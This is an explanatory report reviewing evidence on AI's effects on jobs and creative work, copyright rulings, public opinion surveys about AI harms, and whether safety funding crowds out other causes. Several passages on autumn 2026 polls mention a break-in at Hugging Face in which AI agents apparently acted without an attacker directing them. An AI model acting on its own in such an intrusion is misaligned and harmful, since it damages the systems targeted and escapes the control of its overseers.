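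A town can lose jobs even when national employment rises. If a call centre that employs 400 people in a small town closes, and companies in distant cities hire 500 engineers, national employment rises by 100, but few of the 400 will get those engineering jobs. The IMF's *New Skills and AI Are Reshaping the Future of Work* (2026) reports that in regions with high demand for AI skills, employment in occupations vulnerable to AI was 3.6% lower after five years than in regions with less demand. A study of the whole country could miss this if employment grew in other regions or occupations.

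### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

American employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November 2026, 71% more than in October, according to the *Challenger Report*, a monthly count by the outplacement company Challenger, Gray & Christmas (Blumenfeld, 2026). Employers gave AI as the reason for 20,992 of these cuts, or 28%. From January to November, they attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, about 21% of the total (*US-Arbeitsmarkt*, 2026). The firm's Andy Challenger said that consumer goods makers and insurers had joined technology companies in citing AI (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026).

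These are announced plans, and nobody has checked the reasons employers gave for them. A company that hired too many people may prefer to tell investors that it is cutting jobs because it is adopting AI. Total announced cuts in the first eleven months were also 41% lower than a year earlier, so employers cited AI for a large share of a smaller total.

An OECD survey of more than 8,000 employers in 13 countries found few job cuts that employers attributed mainly to AI, Kurir's *Mladi bez iskustva prvi na udaru* reports. Among employers that use AI, 11% had reduced their staff in the past year and 39% had increased it. Only 9% of those that made cuts, or about 1% of all employers using AI, said AI was the main reason. Where AI contributed to cuts, 47% of employers said early-career workers were hit harder, and 9% said the opposite.

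### Will new jobs replace the old ones?

Past technologies eventually created a lot of work. David Autor and colleagues estimated in *New Frontiers* (2024) that about 60% of Americans employed in 2018 had kinds of jobs that did not exist in 1940. AI also often changes a job without abolishing it. The ILO's evidence review, *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization*, finds that AI mainly rearranges the tasks within jobs.

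New work may take time to appear, however. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) looks at American industries between 1978 and 1998, when computers spread through offices, and separates existing firms from new ones. It argues that job losses show up before job creation. If so, studies done soon after a technology arrives will overstate the lasting damage. The ADP study is open to this objection because it follows a fixed set of firms and includes few with under ten employees. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results when they let firms enter and leave the sample, but they accept that small new businesses could be hiring people who don't appear in their data.

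The historical record is a good reason to doubt that work will run out. It is less reassuring for an individual typist or translator, because the new jobs often go to other people in other places, sometimes a generation later. AI also may not follow the same pattern. If AI systems could eventually do most of the new tasks too, employers would have less reason to hire people for them.

### Three ways to devalue creative work

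People who say that AI devalues creative work may mean any of three harms. First, an illustrator might lose income because a publisher that used to pay her for book covers now generates them with AI. Second, an AI company might have copied her portfolio to train its model without asking, and she would have a complaint about that even if her commissions had doubled. Third, readers might start to assume that every illustration is machine-made, or she might stop finding the work worthwhile, even if her earnings stay the same.

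These harms need different evidence and different remedies. A royalty would compensate her for the use of her portfolio but wouldn't bring the publisher back.

### Lost commissions and lower prices

Freelance websites provide some of the best data, because they record each job and often its price. In *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025), Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu compared postings for work that AI can do with postings for work that relies on manual skills. After ChatGPT's release, postings for writing and programming fell by about 21% relative to those for manual work. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) also cites this figure as a sign of early substitution. Postings for image creation fell by about 17% after image generators became available.

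The comparison with manual work accounts for changes that affected the whole website, such as a general fall in demand, but not for something that affected only writing and programming at the same time. Clients might also have moved to another website or begun hiring people directly.

*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2024), by Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou, followed individual freelancers on Upwork, one of the largest freelancing websites. After ChatGPT appeared, writers and others in exposed occupations got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less. Freelancers with excellent records did no better than the rest. These effects were much smaller than the fall in postings. Both studies measured the effects of early models, so neither shows what clients are doing in 2026.

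Surveys reach people who don't use such websites, but they are less reliable. In January 2024 the Society of Authors, a British trade union for writers, illustrators and translators, surveyed its members and other authors and received about 800 replies. Among those who replied, 26% of illustrators and 36% of translators said they had already lost work because of generative AI, and 37% of illustrators and 43% of translators said it had lowered the value of their income.

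The University of Cambridge's Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy surveyed 258 published British novelists for a report in November 2025, and 39% said that AI had already reduced their income. People who are angry or worried about AI are more likely to answer such surveys, and a novelist whose sales fall can't easily tell whether AI is the reason. Translators had also faced cheap machine translation for years before ChatGPT. The surveys are good evidence that some creators are losing money, but not good evidence of how many.

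### Unpaid use of work in training

Courts have considered this harm directly, and their main rulings in 2025 differed. American copyright law allows some copying without permission as "fair use", depending partly on whether the copying serves a new purpose and whether it damages the market for the original.

Three authors sued Anthropic over books it had used to train Claude. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use, and so was scanning printed copies that Anthropic had bought. But Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million books from pirate websites and kept them in a permanent library, and he ruled that this was not fair use. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion for roughly half a million books, or about $3,000 each before legal fees. Authors often have to share the payment with their publishers.

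Anthropic's copyright settlement was the largest known in American history, but it did not establish a right to payment for training. Anthropic paid because of how it had obtained the books. The ruling would have allowed it to buy one copy of each, scan it and train on it without paying the author anything more.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, another judge in the same court, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta in a similar case brought by 13 authors. He wrote that the plaintiffs had made the wrong arguments, and that training without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances because AI could flood the market with competing books. Alsup had rejected that argument about competition, comparing it to a complaint that teaching children to write well produces more competitors. In an earlier case, a third judge decided that the legal research company Ross Intelligence could not claim fair use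 after it copied material from Thomson Reuters to build a rival product. Ross's system did not generate text, so the ruling is only a partial guide to how courts might treat chatbots.

European courts disagreed too. In November 2025 a court in Munich held that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised German song lyrics and could reproduce them. A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled that an image model made by Stability AI was not itself an infringing copy, since it did not store the photographs it was trained on. The London court did not decide whether the training was lawful, because Getty Images, which brought the case, had dropped that claim for lack of evidence that the training took place in Britain.

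Companies have used creators' work without asking or paying, in some cases unlawfully. Whether creators are owed payment for the training itself is partly a legal question and partly a moral one, and employment data can't settle either. The royalty schemes that Hazra and colleagues recommend would need a new law or a voluntary agreement wherever courts accept training as fair use.

### Loss of standing or meaning

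In six experiments with nearly 3,000 people, Blaine Horton, Michael White and Sheena Iyengar found that participants valued the same picture less when its label said AI had made it. *Bias Against AI Art Can Enhance Perceptions of Human Creativity* (2023) also reports that seeing AI-made art beside human-made art could make the human work seem more creative.

That respect depends on knowing who made the work. In *AI-Generated Poetry Is Indistinguishable from Human-Written Poetry and Is Rated More Favorably* (2024), Brian Porter and Edouard Machery asked 1,634 people to tell poems by ChatGPT from poems by famous poets. The participants were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In a second experiment, people who were told nothing about who wrote the poems preferred the AI's. Most participants did not read poetry regularly, so an editor might well do better.

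Creators' own sense of meaning is harder to measure. In the Cambridge survey, 51% of novelists thought it likely that AI would eventually replace their work entirely. In a 2024 survey of more than 15,000 members of the German and French music rights societies GEMA and SACEM, which paid for the research, 71% feared that AI would leave creators unable to make a living from their work. Many creators are afraid for their profession, but these answers don't establish that they now find less meaning in their work or that audiences have stopped caring who wrote a novel or a song.

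### Who gains from cheaper creative tools?

A village theatre that could never afford an illustrator can now use AI to make a decent poster, and no illustrator loses a commission. But when a publisher generates a cover that it used to pay £400 for, an illustrator loses the £400 that the publisher saves. We therefore can't tell from the number of AI-generated pictures how many replaced paid work.

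Some artists also benefit. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Human Creativity, and Art* (2024), by Eric Zhou and Dokyun Lee, studied more than four million works on an art-sharing website. Artists who adopted image generators produced about 25% more, and over time their work attracted about 50% more favourites per view. In an experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024), writers who could get story ideas from AI wrote stories that readers judged better but that resembled one another more. The improvement was greater for writers who had scored low on a test of creativity.

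This is a good answer to anyone who thinks AI is bad for creativity as such. It doesn't answer the illustrator's complaint, because those who gain are mostly different people from those who lose, and nothing obliges them to compensate her. Favourites on a website also aren't income, and if every artist produces 25% more, clients may pay less for each picture.

### What is still a forecast

Researchers have measured an early drop in freelance work. They have also measured a fall in young people's employment in American occupations exposed to AI, though they dispute its size and cause. Court records document the unpaid use of books to train AI. Mass unemployment and the collapse of creative professions are forecasts.

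The best-known projection for creators comes from a study commissioned in 2024 by CISAC, an international confederation of societies that collect royalties. It projected that by 2028 AI could put 24% of music creators' revenues at risk, and 21% for creators in film and television, with a combined loss of €22 billion over five years. CISAC campaigns for payment from AI companies, and the result depends on assumptions about how quickly audiences accept AI-made music and films. The figures are forecasts and don't measure income that creators have already lost.

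In the OECD survey, 71% of employers using AI expected it to have no effect on their total staff over the following year, while 19% expected growth and 9% expected cuts. But they were asked only about their own firms over one year, and Amodei's prediction runs until 2030.

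## What does the public worry about most?

Surveys support the critics' claims about jobs better than their claims about automated decisions and creative work. Job losses rank near the top in most surveys that list them among the harms of AI. But people worry at least as much about deception, fraud and hacking, and rather less about biased decisions or the copying of artists' work. Pollsters hardly ever ask about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, so there is little evidence of how the public would rank them.

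### How the question shapes the answer

People may rank the same harms differently depending on whether a pollster asks how worried they are about each one, which is the worst, or what the government should do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90 out of 100 people are very worried about online scams and 60 about a man-made pandemic, so scams come first. If they have to choose the worse of the two, 70 might choose the pandemic, because it could kill their families. If the pollster asks where the government should do more, scams might come first again, because many people assume that health agencies already prepare for pandemics.

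Which harm ranks first in a poll depends partly on which harms the pollster lists. In a poll described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 29% said higher electricity costs were their biggest concern about AI, 24% chose blackouts and 21% chose job losses. If the pollster had left out the two electricity options, job losses might have come first, and critics could have cited the poll as proof that Americans fear unemployment most.

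The choice of answers also affects the results. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys. In June 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults how they felt about AI. 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer. In March, Quinnipiac University asked 1,397 adults whether AI would do more harm or more good, with no middle answer, and 34% said more good. Still, more people were negative than positive in all five surveys.

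Roser left out polls whose participants sign themselves up, because these can be badly wrong. One such poll suggested that 20% of Americans under 30 thought the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, the figure was 3%. Two of the most detailed comparisons of AI harms, described below, recruited participants through commercial online services, so their rankings are less reliable than those of the best national polls.

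### American polls in the autumn of 2026

The main American polls of September and October 2026 followed the break-in at Hugging Face and calls by the heads of AI companies for slower development. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 69% of the 1,277 adults in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September said they had followed the news about those calls. Their answers may partly reflect that coverage.

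In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 38% of people were very concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" and 35% were somewhat concerned, for a total of 73%. But people can be "somewhat concerned" about something they think is unlikely. When ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked 2,545 adults about the risks of AI on 9–13 October, 33% said there was a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. That is close to Quinnipiac's 38% who were very concerned, so the two polls agree better than 73% and 33% would suggest.

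Quinnipiac also found that 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same order in a CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September. Most respondents worried that AI models would harm people on their own, but even more worried that people would use the models to harm others.

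These answers give some support to safety researchers who put misuse first, especially since the agents at Hugging Face had acted without an attacker directing them. But neither pollster specified the kind of misuse. One respondent may have imagined a biological weapon, and another a fake video or a scam call using a cloned voice. Quinnipiac's question also did not let respondents name job loss as their greatest worry.

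The Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked 2,140 adults on 24–28 September what the government should do about AI. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Most also thought it highly important to limit environmental harm and help the economy grow. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

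If 80% of people want human control and 80% want protection for workers, at least 60% must want both, so most Americans don't regard the two as alternatives. The poll can't show which they would choose if they had to give one up. A truck driver in Minnesota told the AP that he worried most about self-driving trucks taking jobs, including his own, but he also mentioned the killer robots in *The Terminator*.

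Some poll results are too vague to support either side. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent "serious harm to society", which could mean a pandemic, mass unemployment or widespread disinformation. Answers about stopping AI also depend on how the question is worded, and more people evidently support a temporary halt than a permanent one. CBS News found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely, but 30% of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.

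### Did the summer's incidents create these worries?

Americans' general view of AI was already poor before the break-in. In March, 55% told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 53% said so in September. In a June Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% were worried about increased use of AI, up from 68% in 2023 (Lange and Rozen, 2026, *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out*). Many were also suspicious of AI companies. In a survey of 13–15 May published by CBS News (2026), 78% thought AI developers were trying to replace human workers, and the same share thought they were trying to give themselves more power.

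Worry about human survival may have grown more. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reported that around 60% of people in earlier polls were concerned about losing control of AI. Quinnipiac's 73% is higher, but the questions differed, so it's unclear how much of the increase is real.

### Fear for other people's jobs

Far more people expect AI to reduce the number of jobs than worry about losing their own. In March, 70% of Americans thought AI would reduce the number of jobs, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In June, half told Reuters/Ipsos they feared AI could put someone in their household out of work. But Saad's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026), published by the polling company Gallup, found that only 27% of workers worried that technology could make their own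 job obsolete, up seven percentage points from a year earlier. Gallup's question covered all technology, so the share worried about AI in particular could be lower.

CBS News found a similar gap in September. More workers thought AI would make their own jobs easier than harder, though people tended to expect fewer jobs overall.

Much of the worry about jobs is a forecast about what will happen to other people, which complicates the critics' contrast between a hypothetical weapon and the troubles people already have. The worry may still be well founded, particularly among the young. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) describes growing concern about jobs in the age group whose employment in occupations exposed to AI has fallen, according to American payroll records.

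### What happens when people rate many harms

The longest list comes from a study for the website Clearer Thinking by Travis M., in *Study Report*. In October 2025, 403 Americans rated 16 concerns about AI from 0, "not at all concerned", to 4, "extremely concerned". These were the results, from most to least worrying:

1. Misinformation, including fabricated videos
2. Scams and the manipulation of individuals
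3. Authoritarian control
4. Elimination of jobs
5. Concentration of power
6. Autonomous weapons
7. Handing more and more control to AI
8. Ideological bias
9. Plagiarism of human work
10. Bias and discrimination
11. Inequality
12. People secretly using AI
13. Superintelligence
14. Low-quality AI content
15. Relationships with AI
16. Suffering by AI systems

The first three items ranked clearly above everything from fifth place down, and the suffering of AI systems ranked clearly last, but many of the others were rated too closely to put in a definite order. Participants' average rating was at least "somewhat concerned" for every item except the last.

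People who worried a lot about one item also tended to worry about the others. Each person's general level of concern accounted for about half of the variation in the answers, so many participants were probably expressing a broad unease about AI as well as a judgement about each harm. Half of the participants read longer descriptions with examples, and their ratings were only 0.14 points higher on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

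Three of the top five concerns were harms to democracy (misinformation, authoritarian control and concentrated power), which supports the critics who worry about democracy. Scams, which ranked second, are deliberate misuse, but not the kind that companies' thresholds for catastrophic harm are meant to prevent.

The October 2026 poll for ABC News and the Washington Post also asked about several risks. Hacking of secure computer systems came first, with 73% calling the risk high. Next were the elimination of many jobs (65%), people losing the ability to make decisions without AI (62%), and greater economic inequality (54%). Human extinction was well below the rest at 33%. The poll used a random sample, so it is better evidence about the country as a whole, but it compared fewer harms.

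British answers were somewhat different. In an official survey from 2023, the public most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime as ways AI might harm people's lives, with worse customer service fourth. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI researchers picked the same top three. It also mentions a Pew comparison of the American public with 1,013 AI experts, in which the experts were more optimistic about AI but both groups wanted more regulation.

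People may put deception near the top because they have experienced it. *How do people feel about AI?* reports on a survey of 3,513 people in Britain by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. In it, 61% said they had encountered false information produced with AI, 58% said they had encountered financial fraud that used AI, and 58% said they had encountered deepfakes. These figures are self-reported, and people can't always tell whether a scammer used AI.

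### Which warnings would make people act

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues had 1,063 Americans choose between warnings about AI, because ratings let people call everything important. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. They wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a politician.

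Each person answered 15 questions. Every question showed four of the messages, chosen at random, and the person picked the most and the least compelling. In a simple version of the scoring, if people saw a message 100 times and picked it as the most compelling 40 times and the least compelling 15 times, it would score 25. A score of zero means people picked a message as most and least compelling equally often.

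Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction, which had a modest score. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk came last overall.

This is good evidence that a campaign about extinction would have struggled in October 2025, but weaker evidence about what people fear, since someone may be afraid of extinction but find a slogan about it unconvincing or doubt that a petition would help. Three messages are also a small sample of what a campaigner could say on a subject. For example, the mental health theme would have scored about zero without one unsuccessful message about an AI therapist, which lowered its average.

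Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that the result for extinction was weak because people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to relate to a danger unlike anything in their lives. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. The test was run nine months before the break-in at Hugging Face, so warnings about loss of control might be more persuasive now.

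Even the most successful theme may not get people to act. People in focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often believed it was up to them to retrain.

Critics should also be careful about citing this study in support, because Trippenbach and colleagues want to reduce catastrophic risks. They recommend talking about jobs and children because public anger about these subjects could lead to safety tests, independent audits and liability rules, which might also help prevent a catastrophe. They admit this could fail if governments settled for narrow measures, such as age limits on chatbots.

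### Where the disputed harms rank

The table shows the results for the harms in this dispute from the three American studies that compared several harms. The entries for automated decisions refer to bias and discrimination, the closest item on any of the studies' lists.

| Study | First place | Jobs | Automated decisions | Creative work | CBRN weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travis M., 16 concerns | Misinformation | 4th | 10th | 9th | Not listed |
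| ABC/Post/Ipsos in The Pulse of NH, five risks reported | Hacking | 2nd | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Trippenbach and colleagues, six themes | Jobs | 1st | Not listed | Not listed | 3rd |

The critics' case is strongest on jobs. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, voters given a direct choice between economic disruption and AI escaping human control again leaned towards the economic concern. Neither option involved an attack with a weapon, so the result doesn't show that voters would put jobs ahead of preventing one.

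*Automated decisions* worry people when a pollster describes them, but many people don't know that such systems exist. In the British survey of October and November 2024, only 18% had heard of AI that assesses whether someone qualifies for welfare benefits. Once it was described to them, 59% were concerned about it, up from 44% two years earlier. People are unlikely to name a system they have never heard of as their greatest fear, so a general list of harms may understate how much they would object to it.

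In the same survey, 72% said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, and 65% said they would be reassured by a procedure for appealing against its decisions. In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, 76% of Americans said employers should disclose when AI evaluates workers or applicants. About a third would let AI assist with hiring as long as a person made the final decision, and 26% would let it assist with decisions about parole.

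*Creative work* seldom appears in these surveys. Plagiarism came ninth in the Clearer Thinking study, about the middle of the list. In a survey of 1,330 American adults in February and March 2026, 43% expected AI to have a negative effect on films, music and other arts, and 22% a positive one, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These results don't show that harm to the arts is one of people's main worries about AI, which isn't surprising, because most people don't earn a living from creative work.

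CBRN weapons were an option only in the message test, where they scored higher than inequality, mental health and extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues think tension between countries may have raised the score. The autonomous weapons in the Clearer Thinking study were armed drones that choose their own targets, which is closer to Khlaaf's concern about military AI than to the fear that a chatbot could help a terrorist.

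People fear such weapons even without AI. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 Americans to pick up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction. Nuclear war was the most common choice, at 55%, and 26% picked a pandemic. But someone can fear a nuclear war between states without believing that AI makes one more likely.

A better test of the critics' claim would list an AI-assisted biological attack alongside job losses, unfair benefit decisions and lost creative work. The pollster could ask people to rate each one, choose the worst, and divide a fixed budget among them. None of these surveys did all of this.

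### Which worries cross party lines?

Safety researchers defend a narrow focus on weapons partly by arguing that other harms divide the political parties. Polls show such a divide on discrimination and inequality, but not on jobs. In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, majorities of all partisan groups saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs. Most Democrats and Republicans in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to protect workers and to keep AI under human control.

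Democrats and Republicans differed much more on inequality, with 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans seeing a high risk that AI would increase it. In the Clearer Thinking study, more conservative participants were also slightly less worried about inequality and discrimination, but politics made no meaningful difference to participants' overall concern.

Concern about catastrophic risks also differs by party. In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, 40% of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 24% of Republicans. The messages about weapons of mass destruction, by contrast, appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants. An institute that worked on both weapons and jobs might therefore have broader support than one that worked on only one.

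### Worry and political priority

People can worry about a danger without wanting politicians to spend much time on it. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a quarter of voters as thinking extinction is likely but not ranking AI among their top two issues.

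It is probably too harsh to say that voters "don't care". With only two choices, a voter who can't pay the rent may leave out a danger that seems decades away, or one that no politician seems able to prevent. But the result is still a reason not to treat 27% as a measure of demand for action.

In June 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland) about important problems. AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. This may complicate the critics' case, because people who worry that AI will take jobs may want a government to deal with unemployment in general rather than write new rules for AI.

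Australians gave more weight to catastrophe when a survey described it in numbers. Noetel (2026) reports in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* that 80% of 933 people would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Half would not accept even a 1% risk in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

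This is some of the best evidence that the public takes unlikely disasters seriously. However, the survey supplied the 5% figure, and people who answered on that basis may not believe the risk is that high. They also gave up nothing by agreeing to a delay, while a real one could postpone medicines and higher wages. The published results also do not show how people rank a catastrophe against job losses or unfair decisions.

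### What can public worry settle?

Public worry is a poor guide to how large a risk is. For example, 73% of Americans are concerned about extinction, but their concern does not make it more likely. Most people have no special knowledge of virology or of how companies hire, and they may overestimate how common something is after a dramatic news story. Neither side can therefore use a poll in place of laboratory trials or employment records.

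For some harms, though, the worry is part of the damage. A worker who fears losing her job may put off buying a home, even if she keeps the job. People who expect every video to be fake may stop believing genuine ones. Researchers can use surveys to help measure these effects, but they would have to ask people what they have done differently as well as how worried they are.

Public worry matters more to the question of who should rank the harms. If Chauncey Starr was right to leave that decision to the public, a company can't make it alone, and its leaders have little public mandate to try. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development. These results strengthen the critics' demand for outside control, and they support it for biological weapons tests as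 much as for hiring software.

A majority isn't always a fair judge of harms that fall mainly on a minority. In the British survey, 39% of the public were concerned about police use of facial recognition, compared with 57% of Black people and 52% of Asian people. Most people will never have to fight a false accusation from a benefits office, so a national ranking may put that harm near the bottom, however badly it affects those who do. This is one reason to protect them through legal rights that don't depend on what the majority fears most.

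## Does the priority take attention, money or law away from other harms?

Donors give far more to AI safety than to projects on AI and work, rights or democracy, but there is little evidence that they took the money from those causes. In experiments, people who read about AI catastrophes mostly kept worrying about present harms. California's governor signed a law on catastrophic risk in 2025 and vetoed a bill on automated decisions at work, then signed a weaker version of that bill a year later. The critics' best evidence is that some public bodies dropped discrimination from their lists while keeping weapons on them.

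### What would count as crowding out

Suppose a foundation spends $10 million on preventing pandemics and $2 million on workers' rights. The pandemic spending crowds out workers' rights only if the foundation would have given workers more had it never funded pandemic prevention. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so a fair test needs a comparison.

- *Attention.* Researchers can show warnings about catastrophe to some people and not to others, then compare how much the two groups care about other harms.
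- *Money.* They can check whether donors cut grants for work and rights as they spend more on catastrophic risks, and whether those donors would ever have supported such causes.
- *Law.* They can look for bills on work or discrimination that lawmakers dropped or weakened to make room for a bill on catastrophic risk.

Each step in the argument needs its own evidence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. It argues that ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the talk, and that more investment wouldn't necessarily stop anyone from dealing with present harms. However, it accepts that technology executives could distract from those harms by resisting regulation and offering to regulate themselves.

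### Do warnings about catastrophe make people care less about other harms?

The best evidence on attention comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They registered their hypotheses in advance, then ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total, mostly Americans.

In each experiment, one group read five news headlines, with opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about AI's immediate harms to society, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ only in topic. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and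 how large its impact would be.

The headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential disaster by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms by 0.18 points. In the third and largest experiment, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones and expected the two to have about the same impact.

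One result supports the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi tested dozens of hypotheses, and with so many tests some results will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed statistical significance, and it did not reappear in the third experiment. The experiments are therefore good evidence against a large distracting effect on ordinary readers, though not against a small one.

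### Why this doesn't settle the matter for legislators

A person in an experiment can rate two dangers nine out of ten, but a minister with room for one AI bill this year has to choose between them, and so does a committee chair with three weeks of hearings left. Legislators also hear from lobbyists, advisers and constituents for years, while the participants in the experiments read five headlines once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but do not settle what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulation.

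The headlines were also about AI escaping human control, not about a terrorist using a chatbot, so the experiments didn't test how a warning about weapons affects other worries. Such a warning might displace them more, because people already take terrorism seriously. Or it might remind people of other criminals who use AI, such as scammers, and increase their concern about those too.

News coverage gives some idea of what legislators read. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that 31% of a sample of 7,983 American articles reported on malicious actors, while about 20% reported on discrimination or toxic content. But "malicious actors" can include fraud and disinformation as well as weapons, and one article can count under several headings. The totals also can't show whether a story about a pathogen replaced one about a benefits office.

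### Where the donors' money goes

The largest donor by far is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and her husband, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It published its totals in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The grants platform Manifund compares 13 AI safety funders in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

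On the other side, ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Mellon, announced a coalition called Humanity AI in 2025. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million*, the coalition wants to give people a say in how AI affects them. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, supports community groups through a separate fund, which it describes in *Supporting Communities* (2026).

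| Money | Amount | What it pays for | Why the figure can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All funders listed by Manifund | About $570 million in 2025; about $1.85 billion expected in 2026 | AI safety | Some grants count twice, and many figures are estimates |
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety | $351 million in 2025; over $1 billion expected in 2026 | Technical safety, security and training of researchers | Already part of the total above, where Manifund counts it differently |
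| Coefficient Giving, biosecurity | $65 million in 2025; over $150 million by September 2026 | Reducing biological risks | Not all of these risks involve AI |
| Humanity AI | $500 million over five years | Democracy, education, culture, work and security | Leaves out other foundations and what unions spend |
| OpenAI Foundation's community fund | $50 million in 2025 and again in 2026 | Community services, the arts and local journalism | Helps groups explore AI as well as influence it |

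Humanity AI's pledge averages $100 million a year, and the safety funders expect to give more than 18 times that in 2026. This comparison exaggerates the gap because it sets one coalition against most of a field. But the two totals would be close only if Humanity AI were a small part of the spending on work and democracy.

Only a minority of safety money goes to preventing weapons misuse. In 2025 Coefficient Giving committed more than five times as much to AI safety as to biosecurity. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Geoffrey Irving's new organisation for research on alignment, or making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Another safety donor, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, gave 86% of its 2025 grants to AI and 7% to biology, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. If safety donors are crowding out other causes, that is probably due more to work on loss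 of control than to work on weapons.

These donors also probably would not have paid for workers' rights otherwise. Coefficient Giving says it is increasing its grants for global health and farm animal welfare this year too. If it stopped funding AI work, the money would be more likely to go to those causes than to a trade union. The foundations in Humanity AI announced new spending while safety funding was growing quickly, so the two sides do not seem to be dividing a fixed sum, though Humanity AI's funding might have grown faster without the competition.

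Skilled people may be scarcer than money. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and it encourages its grantees to pay higher salaries to compete for talent. A statistician who could examine hiring software might therefore join a better-paying safety organisation instead, a form of crowding out that would not appear in any table of grants.

The OpenAI Foundation could provide a better test, because it is one donor paying for both kinds of work. An advisory board that included the labour leader Dolores Huerta recommended that OpenAI give its non-profit significantly more resources, and that communities be consulted about AI's effects on them during grant planning. In March 2026 the foundation pledged $1 billion in grants over a year, partly for health research and partly to reduce AI's effects on jobs, the economy and mental health, according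 to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). Manifund reports that the foundation is developing its work on the economy as a separate programme. But by November the foundation had not published a list of its grants for what it calls AI resilience, which includes defences against biological and cyber threats, so outsiders can't yet compare its funding for the two kinds of work.

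### Public money

Government budgets are even harder to compare. In its research plans, DSIT, the British science and technology ministry, gives the AI Security Institute £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year for the following four years. The institute also studies fraud and child abuse, so only part of this money goes to research on weapons.

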